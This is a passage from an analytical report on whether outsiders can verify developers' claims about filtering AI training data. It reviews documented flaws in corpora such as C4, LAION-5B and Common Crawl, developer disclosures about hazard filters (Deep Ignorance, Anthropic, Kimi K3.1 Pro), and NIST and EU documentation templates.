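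Bandy and Vincent found no published correction. According to the project's web page, people should collect their own version from Smashwords, the ebook site the books came from. Anyone who followed that advice would have collected a different set of books under the same name.

### What C4's blocklist removed

C4 is a closer parallel to hazard filtering because its creators removed text based on its content. Raffel and colleagues built the corpus from Common Crawl. To remove "offensive language", one of their filters dropped every page that contained any word on a public blocklist. They named the list and published their code, so others could check the description, although running the code cost thousands of dollars.

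In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, or by about 21%. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a long document has more chances to include a listed word. For the same reason, a blocklist of pathogen names would be likely to remove long scientific papers.

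Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The 31% is only a rough estimate of the filter's precision, because Raffel and colleagues also wanted to remove hateful and obscene text, and Dodge and colleagues judged whole groups instead of single documents. Still, it suggests that much of the removed text was harmless.

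The blocklist also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect model behind these figures was trained on tweets and may be unreliable on long web pages, but the gap is very wide. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. It was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a mistaken match does almost no harm.

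Raffel and colleagues described the blocklist accurately, but readers could easily have assumed that the removed pages were offensive, and nobody could have corrected that assumption without comparing the versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. They also aimed to keep only natural English, yet the largest single source in C4 was Google's patent website. More than 10% of the patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine translations.

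Dodge and colleagues did not measure how much offensive text the blocklist missed, but they point out that people can write hateful or lewd text without using any listed word. They published both versions of the corpus, along with a third that had only a language filter. They recommended that dataset creators stop using blocklists and document what they exclude. A developer could hardly publish the documents that a hazard filter removed, but could let an auditor make the same comparison in private.

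### Unusable text in multilingual corpora

In large multilingual corpora, a program usually labels the text by language. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (*Quality at a Glance*, 2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check whether the text matched its labels. For each of 205 combinations of dataset and language, volunteers read a random sample of up to 100 lines and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, in datasets of translations, wrongly translated.

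Of the 205 samples, 15 had no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were correct. Some labels were completely wrong. Much of the "Hawaiian" text in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, was Twi, a language of Ghana. In JW300, a dataset of translations that the team checked only for labelling, the "Zambian sign language" section consisted of English text paired with copies of itself.

| Dataset | Correct, each language counted equally | Correct, weighted by amount of text | Samples less than half correct |
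|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |

The difference between the two averages helps explain why few people had noticed the problem. Eight large languages with almost perfect text make up more than 63% of mC4, so a random sample of lines from the whole corpus would have looked mostly good. A hazard filter could have a similar problem. It might work well on English web pages and badly on chemistry papers in Russian, with little effect on its overall recall.

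The CCAligned paper reported a precision above 90%, based on annotators' checks of document pairs in six languages. That is compatible with the 29% in the table, because Kreutzer and colleagues checked sentence pairs and concentrated on languages with little text. But anyone who applied the 90% figure to the whole dataset would have been badly wrong. A recall figure for a hazard filter could mislead in the same way if it were measured on a few easy topics.

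The 205 samples are not representative either, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the languages with the least text in each dataset. They describe their figures as rough estimates. Some volunteers did not speak the language they were checking. On a subset of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct.

At least one maintainer, Pedro Ortiz Suarez, who had helped create OSCAR, co-wrote the audit. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) then introduced a new version of OSCAR that uses a list of about 3.7 million web addresses to identify adult pages. The list can't identify adult pages on sites that nobody has added to it.

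Cleaning the existing corpora would also have removed much of their correct text. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a better language filter over the noisiest parts of CCAligned, the median share of correct text rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, and Stability AI used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In an August 2021 announcement, LAION had listed specific measures for filtering out child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A classifier also scored the images by how likely they were to be unsafe, and people could use the scores to exclude some of them.

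*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports the Stanford Internet Observatory's check of the dataset. According to the AI Incident Database, Thiel started with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. Thiel then compared the images with databases of known abuse material, using ordinary file hashes and PhotoDNA, a program that recognises an image even after small changes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches, so the researchers did not have to view the images.

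Thiel found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely CSAM, or about one in every 5.8 million entries. A random sample of a million entries would most likely have contained none, so it made sense to search where such images were most likely to be. But a targeted search cannot show how common the images are in the rest of the dataset. Measuring the recall of LAION's original filters would also require a count of the illegal links they removed.

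The day before Stanford published the report, LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets and said it had applied "rigorous filters" before releasing them. The filters existed, so the statement was more misleading than false. LAION's leaders had also known that such images might be in their data, as 404 Media reported, citing the organisation's public chats.

LAION (2024) was much more candid when it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. It acknowledged that its filters had missed illegal links, and that current filters alone "are not reliable enough to guarantee protection". It also complained, with some justification, that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or longer.

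To clean the dataset, LAION compared hashes of its images and links with about 16 million hashes from two child protection organisations and 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links and describes that number as an upper bound on suspected links in the original dataset. Many of the removed links were probably dead by then.

That claim is too strong, because matching against a list finds only material already on it. Thiel had also found new images that outside experts later verified. By LAION's own figures, the two organisations' lists matched at most 1,147 links between them, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236, nearly half, came only from Thiel's list. LAION also relied on digests that change when someone resizes or recompresses an image, so it could have missed altered copies. LAION's narrower claim, that Re-LAION-5B contains no links known to its partners as of July 2024, is much easier to defend.

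Two other details in the announcement are hard to reconcile:

- LAION justifies one of its thresholds by saying that the lowest unsafe score among the matches was 0.95. Its log of the work mentions 92 samples from Thiel with lower scores.
- The dataset shrank from about 5.8 billion entries to 5,526,641,167, a drop of roughly 270 million, but the larger of LAION's two removal counts is 176 million.

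Both discrepancies may have innocent explanations, such as samples that nobody confirmed or entries dropped for technical reasons. But an auditor can find discrepancies like these with simple arithmetic and then ask about them.

Companies and researchers had meanwhile built on the original dataset. Stability AI told reporters that it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). As reported, the statement does not specify what the company filtered for or how much it missed. On Hugging Face, mattmdjaga could not tell from the page of another LAION dataset whether LAION had checked it for child sexual abuse material, and asked in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?* A LAION representative believed that the dataset had been "filtered as much as possible", but did not think LAION had all the digests it would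 need.

### A face filter with a published recall

DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, contains 12.8 billion links to images and is better documented than its predecessor. Its curators wrote in the datasheet that the dataset very likely contained sensitive data. They used a program called SCRFD to find faces, which the download software blurs by default, and published the program's precision (75.87%) and recall (90.53%).

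*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested the blurring on 100,000 randomly chosen images. The face detector SCRFD had found faces in about 25,000 of them. A second detector, from Amazon, found faces in another 1,445. Hong and colleagues checked all of these and confirmed real human faces in 854. At that rate, the whole dataset would contain between 100 million and 119 million images with unblurred faces.

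The estimate is low in one respect because it leaves out faces that both programs missed and images in which SCRFD detected only some of the faces. However, most of the missed faces were tiny, and 21.4% of the links that the team tried to download no longer worked.

The curators' figures had already implied a result of this size. If 76% of the 25,000 detections were right and these made up 91% of all the images with faces, SCRFD would have missed about 2,000 images in every 100,000, or some 250 million in the whole dataset. This calculation is rough, because the curators may have counted faces instead of images, but it shows that even a recall of 90% can leave an enormous amount of material in a large corpus. The documentation was accurate, but readers had to calculate the number of missed images from its figures themselves.

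This case is the most encouraging for hazard filtering because the curators published an error rate, outsiders could test it on a random sample, and the results were broadly consistent with it.

### Articles that stayed in Common Crawl

Many training corpora, including C4 and LAION-5B, start from Common Crawl, so a false statement about what it has removed could affect all of them. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that the archive still contained news articles that publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove. The *New York Times* had said in 2023 that it was pleased Common Crawl had complied. According to PPC Land, the journalist Alex Reisner found many *Times* articles still there. But Common Crawl's public search tool showed "no captures" for the newspaper's website in any crawl from 2013 to 2022, according to Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled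 Articles to AI Developers'*.

Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, denied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organization had lied to publishers. Skrenta explained that Common Crawl cannot edit archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it instead leaves publishers' pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. The "no captures" message, Skrenta wrote, "reflects how indices are generated, not what is stored internally".

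On that account, the search result was correct about the index but misleading about the archive. The account is also hard to reconcile with the *Times*'s statement, after Reisner's findings, that it understood Common Crawl to have deleted most of its articles. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) reports that lawyers for DCN, a publishers' trade group, are considering whether Common Crawl's statements amount to misrepresentation.

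An auditor of a hazard filter could have the same problem. If a developer removed a document from a search index but left it in the underlying files, the auditor's search would not find it, but a training run on those files would still include it.

### Why these cases give no error rate

These cases are too selective to show how often dataset documentation is wrong. Researchers can check only the datasets they can obtain, and they tend to choose ones they already doubt. Kreutzer and colleagues focused on languages with little text, and Thiel searched images already marked as unsafe. A researcher who checked a dataset and found no problems would also have had less reason to publish, so the total number of datasets checked is unknown.

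These cases also don't show how accurately companies describe private corpora, where outsiders are less likely to catch a mistake. Any error rate would also depend on whether researchers counted datasets or statements. BookCorpus's documentation gave the right number of words but the wrong number of books, and 6% of the files broke the stated length rule. That could count as one faulty dataset or as two faulty statements out of three.

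Some newer studies come closer to measuring errors in documentation, but none provides an error rate for statements about filtering. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that 19 of 372 checked values (5.1%) in a set of dataset records were wrong. But a language model had drafted those records from published papers, so the figure measures how often the model miscopied or misinterpreted the papers. In one record, the model took the size and label from a sentence about a different dataset. The figure doesn't include any errors in the papers' own descriptions of their data.

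*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compares papers with the data that people can download. One release had far fewer items in the language under study than its paper described, because the creators had not uploaded some parts. People often repeated the claim that experts had written another dataset, but this was true only of the original English text. These examples show how a false impression can spread, but the study does not give an error rate either.

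Even if auditors could check a random sample of filtering statements against companies' data, their estimate of the error rate would be imprecise. If they checked 100 statements and found ten to be wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. If they found none, it could still be as high as 3%.

Until someone does this, most of what outsiders learn about errors in private corpora will come from the developers. GPT-3 is an early example. Dodge and colleagues recount that a filtering bug left some test questions in its training data, and that OpenAI discovered this only after training had finished. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI disclosed the bug and estimated its effect on the test results. Outsiders could not have found the bug, because OpenAI had not released the training data.

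## What have developers published about their hazard filters?

What developers have published about hazard filtering ranges from code, data and models to a single sentence in a long document. The most open example is the paper Deep Ignorance, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. None of these organisations sells a language model, so they have less to lose from openness than a company would.

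### The most open case

O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist of about 6,000 terms by having a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to bioweapons. These documents accompany WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. To check flagged documents, the team trained a classifier, a version of the small language model ModernBERT, on 198,184 labelled documents.

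The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with 500 billion in the main pretraining stage and 50 billion in a final stage called annealing, or mid-training. This final stage has a larger share of instructional and specialist text. The filter could differ between the stages, so the team tried four combinations.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, answers scored separately | General tests, average |
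|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either version of the hazard test. In the second version, the model never sees the four answers together, so it cannot choose by comparing them. Filtering removed nearly all of the models' advantage over guessing on that version and about half of it on the first, with little effect on general knowledge.

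The paper's "strong filter" is the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. Its "weak filter" is identical in the main stage but adds the classifier in the final stage, where the two together removed only 4.96%. The two models therefore had the same filter for 500 of their 550 billion tokens. A developer who wrote only that the data was "filtered" would leave out all of these details.

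Even the name "weak filter" is ambiguous. The list of released models includes another model with "weak filter" in its name, for which the team used the classifier in both stages. The list marks this model as the one tested in the main experiments, while the main text links to the mixed one. The mark is probably on the wrong row, but an auditor who relied on it would download a model whose filter differs from the one described in the text.

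The threshold made a large difference too. For the weak filter, the team set it at 0.0105, so the classifier rejected any flagged document to which it gave a probability above about 1% of being hazardous. They also released a model whose data was filtered at a threshold of 0.5. With the same blocklist and classifier, that filter removed 0.94% of documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final stage. Documentation that mentioned only a blocklist and a classifier would describe both filters accurately.

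An auditor could not have detected any of these filters from the amount of training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, going over the filtered data slightly more than once to reach that total. In the final stage of the weak filter, they replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

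O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, training data, models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Outsiders can use these to answer questions that the paper leaves open. For example, the paper gives the threshold for sending a document to the classifier as "two or more" listed terms in one sentence and "more than two" in another, and outsiders can check the code to see which rule the team applied.

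The team withheld the documents that the filter removed, as a precaution. Anyone with the code, the term list, the classifier and the original data could run the filter again and recover most of them, so withholding them hardly hinders an auditor and probably gives little protection. The precaution would matter far more for a company whose training data is private.

### An experiment without a deployed model

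Companies that sell models publish less. For the classifiers described earlier, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did publish a threshold (0.939) and a measured effect. On questions from WMDP, the broader test that includes WMDP-Bio, their unfiltered model scored 33.7% and their filtered model 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering reduced the model's margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction in the post's summary.

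Measuring from the guessing baseline is reasonable, because random guessing would still score 25%. But a reader who sees only "33%" may expect a much larger change than 2.9 points. Each score also has a margin of 0.4 points, and the reduction ranges from 25% to 41% at the ends of those margins. The unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment can't show how much a filter would lower a much more capable model's score.

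Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and the 33% figure comes from one that lowered the hazard score without a significant drop on other tests. A threshold picked after seeing the results tends to look better than it is, because part of its advantage may be luck. They did not report the share of documents removed, and they described the models' size only as "medium".

The post also leaves open whether Anthropic filtered the data for any model it sells, because the post covers only models trained for the experiment. Chen and colleagues write in the summary that they experimented with removing information from "our models' pretraining data", which a hurried reader could mistake for a statement about Claude, Anthropic's commercial model.

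Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company did not think filtering was the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei wrote that removing only very specific information had fairly small effects on what models could do, and that broader filtering had mixed results. Filtering more would probably have removed a lot of chemistry and biology that scientists need. Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools.

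This explanation is compatible with the August post, though it sounds like a reversal, because a drop from 33.7% to 30.8% is a small effect even though it is a third of the measurable knowledge. Wei gave no scores, thresholds or removal rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the "very specific" filter was similar to the published one. The explanation also should not count as an admission against Anthropic's interest, since Wei was defending the company's choice of a different safeguard.

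O'Brien and colleagues list the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the documents that mention filtering for harmful content. An auditor who read the system card, the post and Wei's comment would still not know which Claude models, if any, had a filter for weapons information, or how strong it was.

### Short statements in model cards

Developers usually release a model with a model card or system card, which describes the model, its tests and its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues cite six documents from 2025 in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI mention efforts to filter harmful content from pretraining data. In their view, none gives precise details of what the company filtered and how, how much it removed or how it evaluated the result.

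In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues use the model card for OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example. They had some reason to emphasise the gap, since their study was meant to fill it. But the low scores for data processing in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which other researchers compiled, are consistent with their complaint.

The gpt-oss models are a useful test because OpenAI released their weights, so anyone can download them and ask them questions about virology. But outsiders cannot compare the answers with those of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If gpt-oss did badly, the cause could be the filter, a low proportion of scientific papers in the corpus, or later training that taught it to avoid the subject.

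The phrase "harmful content" creates a further difficulty because, as in the Beam report, it need not cover weapons at all.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has published more detail about the effect of its filtering than about the filter itself. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are now on Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error), but kept the general coding data. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

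Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", an older model. This suggests that Moonshot did not repeat the main pretraining stage, so the new model would have kept whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking there. "Removed from the training corpus" may therefore not mean that Moonshot filtered everything from the beginning, although it sounds that way.

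*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement more precisely, reporting that Moonshot removed security-related data from mid-training and security tasks from reinforcement learning. Mid-training normally comes before post-training, so it is unclear whether Moonshot repeated mid-training for the new model or started from a different version of Kimi K3. In either case, "trained without cyberattack material" would overstate what was removed. An auditor would need a list of every training stage and the filter applied in each.

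Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores on the same test: 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On these figures, an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, and the released version scores lower. The filter may have met Moonshot's aim while leaving a model that is very good at hacking.

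The test may have had as few as 21 tasks, because the four scores are exactly what models would get by solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. No smaller number of tasks fits all four scores, but 42 and some larger numbers do. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the data was removed, which could easily be chance, and K3.1 Pro is one task behind DeepSeek's model. An auditor should ask for the number of tasks before drawing any conclusion from the 9.5-point difference.

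If the difference is real, removing the data reduced the gain from post-training by about a sixth. Without the filter, post-training raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security material in general mid-training data as well as to security tasks. Finding software flaws also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot kept on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and much of what a hacker needs to know doesn't fit that description.

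Whether Moonshot's or Anthropic's filter had the larger effect depends on the measure. Moonshot's model lost 9.5 points and Anthropic's lost 2.9, but as a share of the score above chance, the reductions were 10.5% and 33%. Chance is close to zero on Moonshot's test because the model has to take control of a running program.

### Which claims an outsider could check

For each of these four cases, the table shows what someone outside the developer could check about the five claims set out at the beginning, using public materials.

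| Claim | Deep Ignorance | Anthropic's experiment | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter existed as described | Yes, by running the code | No | No | No |
| It covered all the data | Partly, by running it over the published data | No | No | No |
| It removed what it should, at a known error rate | Yes, by labelling samples of kept and removed documents | No | No | No |
| The model trained on the filtered data | Partly, by testing the models and checkpoints | No | Weak evidence from testing the model | Weak evidence from testing the model |
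| Someone made the record at the time, and nobody has altered it | Partly, from dated public versions | No | No | No |

"No" means that outsiders lack the materials to check a statement. It doesn't suggest that the statement is false. Anthropic's post is much more informative than a sentence in a model card, because it explains the method and includes results that were unfavourable to some of the filters. But outsiders can't check its figures without the classifier, the corpus and the trained models.

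Deep Ignorance comes closest to what an auditor needs, but rerunning its filter shows only which documents the filter would remove, not that the training run used the filtered files. Somebody could train a new model on the filtered data and compare it with the released one, but an exact list of the files used in the original run would be cheaper and more convincing.

### Test scores as indirect evidence

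Developers who report test scores offer evidence about the model rather than the data. The reasoning is that a model learns dangerous facts from text, so a model that knows few of them probably saw little of that text. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on what the model is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data and kept model size, design and training settings the same, so they could attribute the fall in score from 43.0% to about 35% to the filtering. Without an unfiltered model for comparison, a low score has many possible explanations.

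A good comparison shows that the change in data had an effect, but not which documents the developer removed. In Deep Ignorance, the four filtered models scored between 29.9% and 31.0%, averaged over the two versions of the hazard test, although one filter removed nearly twice as many final-stage documents as another. A reader could not tell from a score of 30% alone which filter the developers had used.

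A low score is also little evidence of whether the filter spared harmless documents. If a developer removed every page that mentioned a virus, the hazard score would fall, but the model would also lose knowledge of vaccines. The general tests in Deep Ignorance would probably detect a loss that large, but they could miss the loss of a narrower subject that no test question covers.

The evidence is also partly circular. O'Brien and colleagues used papers supplied with WMDP to build their blocklist and train their classifier, and the test's questions came from the same body of papers. The filter was therefore especially good at finding text relevant to the test. That is fine for an experiment on whether filtering can work, but the scores are weaker evidence about hazardous biology that WMDP does not cover. A company that tuned its filter to a public test could get an impressive score and still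 miss most other dangerous material.

Some WMDP-Bio questions can be answered without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the test, which is higher than any score in their table. They therefore removed every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. An auditor should ask whether a developer removed such questions, because otherwise a change in test-taking skill could look like a change in knowledge, or hide one.

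The most troublesome alternative explanation is that the developer left dangerous text in the corpus and then trained the finished model to fail at questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such suppression method, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Both lowered the hazard scores, and on the multiple-choice version circuit breaking lowered them more than filtering did.

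Filtered and circuit-broken models respond differently to further training. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model's hazard score quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. After training on about 300 million tokens of the hazardous papers, the filtered models scored higher, but still below the unfiltered one. An auditor with access to a model's weights could run the Wikipedia test with fairly little compute. A jump in the score would be strong evidence that the model already had the hazardous knowledge before the test.

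A score that stayed low would partly support the claim that the developer filtered its data. But the model might have seen little hazardous text because the developer never collected any, perhaps because it had no licence for the relevant journals. The model might be just as safe in that case, but the developer's claim to have run a filter would still be false.

A high hazard score also doesn't show that a developer skipped the filter, because a filter can run as described and achieve little. As noted earlier, one of the filters that Chen and colleagues tested left the model slightly better at weapons questions. K3.1 Pro still solves 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks.

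Auditors also have to control what the model can look up. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance did almost as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A test with web search on would therefore reveal very little about the training corpus, and could make a well-filtered model look unfiltered.

The ideal comparison requires two models, which is expensive. A research group can train a second model with 6.9 billion parameters, but a company is unlikely to repeat its largest pretraining run just to measure a filter. Moonshot could compare two versions of a very large model because it apparently varied only the later stages of training. To measure filters in the main pretraining stage, companies will probably have to test smaller models and argue that the results carry over to larger ones. They would need evidence for that, since a larger model may be able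 to infer missing facts from the remaining data.

### Why developers say so little

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two commercial reasons for developers' silence about their filters: competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. The recipe for a training corpus is among the most valuable things an AI company owns. A detailed account of the filter would also reveal something about the data the company collected, and a list of removed scientific papers could help a publisher's lawyers. Anthropic told the transparency index that its processing methods were proprietary, which is consistent with competition as a reason.

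Safety is another reason for secrecy. Publishing the removed documents would be dangerous, and even the list of search terms could reveal agents and techniques that most people have never heard of. O'Brien and colleagues could be relatively open because they had filtered proxy knowledge. A company whose experts had listed the most dangerous topics in virology would have a much better reason to withhold details.

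These reasons apply to some details much more than to others. An attacker probably couldn't use the fact that a filter removed 4% of documents, or that it ran during the main pretraining stage as well as at the end. A recall figure is also harmless if the developer leaves out which topics the filter handled worst. A threshold such as 0.939 is useful to an attacker only if they have access to the classifier that produces the scores. Competitors would learn little from any of these numbers.

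Moonshot published a comparison that made its own safeguard look modest, and Chen and colleagues reported filters that failed. Developers can therefore release unflattering results without describing dangerous material, so it is hard to explain by safety alone why they don't disclose removal rates and training stages. Some companies may never have measured removal rates, and others may prefer a statement that nobody can prove wrong.

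## Do official templates and laws ask for more?

A law or official template could make developers disclose more about their filters than they volunteer. Four such documents cover training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft documentation template in July 2026. The European Union has a template for a public summary and a more detailed form for regulators. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of their training data online.

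| Document | Where filtering comes in | Who can see the answer | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft, default dataset profile | "filtering of undesired or prohibited content" | Everyone | No |
| EU public summary | "General description of measures taken" to remove illegal content | Everyone | Yes |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Curation methods, and measures to detect unsuitable data sources | Regulators on request; companies that build on the model see part of it | The form is voluntary, but EU law requires the information |
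| California AB 2013 | "any cleaning, processing, or other modification" | Everyone | Yes |

A developer could complete all four without giving a threshold, a removal count or a recall figure, and none has a question specifically about weapons, pathogens or cyberattacks.

### NIST's draft template

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes one template for datasets and another for models. NIST accepted comments until 16 September for a revision it calls "possibly final". It plans to submit the result to the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, and "shall" in the draft marks only what developers must do to claim conformity.

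NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be required. In the 2026 draft, the dataset template has seven top-level fields, and only the identifying descriptors are required. The composition and provenance field, which covers how the dataset was built and processed, is recommended. A developer can therefore conform with a document that identifies the dataset but doesn't explain how it was made.

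An annex contains a more detailed version, the default dataset profile, which has more than 60 subfields. The composition and provenance field becomes required there, but under NIST's rules it only has to be "populated with something". Filtering belongs in the preprocessing subfield, which is recommended if there was any preprocessing. A developer could write about data sources instead and still conform. A developer who did fill in the preprocessing subfield could meet its description by writing "we filtered undesired content".

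Some of the other subfields would suit a hazard filter better:

- **Data validation** covers tests of the dataset's quality and suitability, and is required if the dataset has a defined use. A recall figure would fit here, but so would a count of duplicates.
- **Risk and impact analyses** should describe known residual risks, which for a hazard filter would include the dangerous text it missed. The subfield is required only if someone has already publicly traced harm to this dataset or a similar one.
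- **Cryptographic signature** is an optional signed list of digests. Croissant has digests but no signatures. With a signed list, an auditor could confirm that nobody had altered it since the holder of the signing key approved it.

The model template would also help clarify which training stages Kimi K3.1 Pro's filter covered. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend a separate dataset entry for each use, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. If developers changed a dataset before training on it, they should link to the original documentation and record their changes.

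### Adding mandatory fields through profiles

Besides the default profile, the draft lets any interested party write a profile for a particular subject area, type of data or level of risk. A profile can add fields, make them mandatory and specify what they must contain. It can also make optional fields mandatory, but it cannot relax the basic template's requirements. For example, Amironesei and Dunietz expect that a profile for medical datasets would require a privacy policy and one for astronomical images would not.

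A safety institute or a group of auditors could therefore write a hazard-filtering profile without waiting for NIST. Developers who claim to conform have to name the profile they followed, so readers could tell a strict profile from the basic template. But developers choose which profile to follow, so a strict one would make little difference unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator insisted on it.

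Amironesei and Dunietz's draft recommends, but doesn't require, that developers publish "factual, technically precise, evidence-based information" and describe how they checked that the documentation is accurate. A record of who reviewed the documentation and when is optional. A false description of a filter would probably still fail to conform to the draft, because a field's contents have to match its definition, but the draft doesn't make anyone responsible for checking.

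They also advise developers to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents, and to use careful judgement about details that could help attackers. Withholding a list of dangerous search terms is sensible, but the draft has no test for when secrecy is justified, so a developer could give the same reason for withholding a harmless removal count. Amironesei and Dunietz expect internal documents, and those for regulators, to be more thorough than public ones, and suggest that teams write internal records at development milestones. An auditor should ask for those records, which are likely to be more detailed and written closer to the time of the filtering.

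### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their legal rights, and most of its questions are about where the data came from.

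The section on removing content covers only material that is illegal under EU law. The Commission's examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Most of what a hazard filter targets is legal, including published research on how viruses spread. Some of it is illegal, because EU law treats instructions for making explosives or hazardous substances for terrorist purposes as terrorist content. But a provider could remove all terrorist content and still keep every virology paper in its training data.

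Providers only have to describe their measures in general terms and don't have to reveal trade secrets. A statement such as "We used keyword lists and classifiers to remove illegal content" would probably comply.

The rest of the summary might not reveal a filter either. Providers do not list a filtered copy of a public dataset as a new dataset, so a developer who removed pathogen research from Common Crawl and one who kept it could both list Common Crawl. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to selecting that part, and might mention a hazard filter there. The reported corpus size will not reveal a filter, because providers only choose from three broad ranges. One range covers text corpora from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a provider could delete 90% of a 5-trillion-token corpus and still report the same range.

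The Commission left out this detail to protect confidential information about data sources and "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller or more open developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been meant as an official summary. They scored all five against 242 criteria, 17 of them about data processing.

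The four official summaries scored between 92% and 100% for transparency about data processing, and Microsoft's document scored 52%. The high scores are not evidence of good hazard filters, because the template requires so little information about hazard filtering. The scores are also based on reading the summaries rather than inspecting the training data.

Blankvoort and colleagues found that the template's narrative format made consistent assessment difficult. They recommend that providers state when a section does not apply, which would avoid the ambiguous blanks that datasheets allow.

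### The EU's form for regulators

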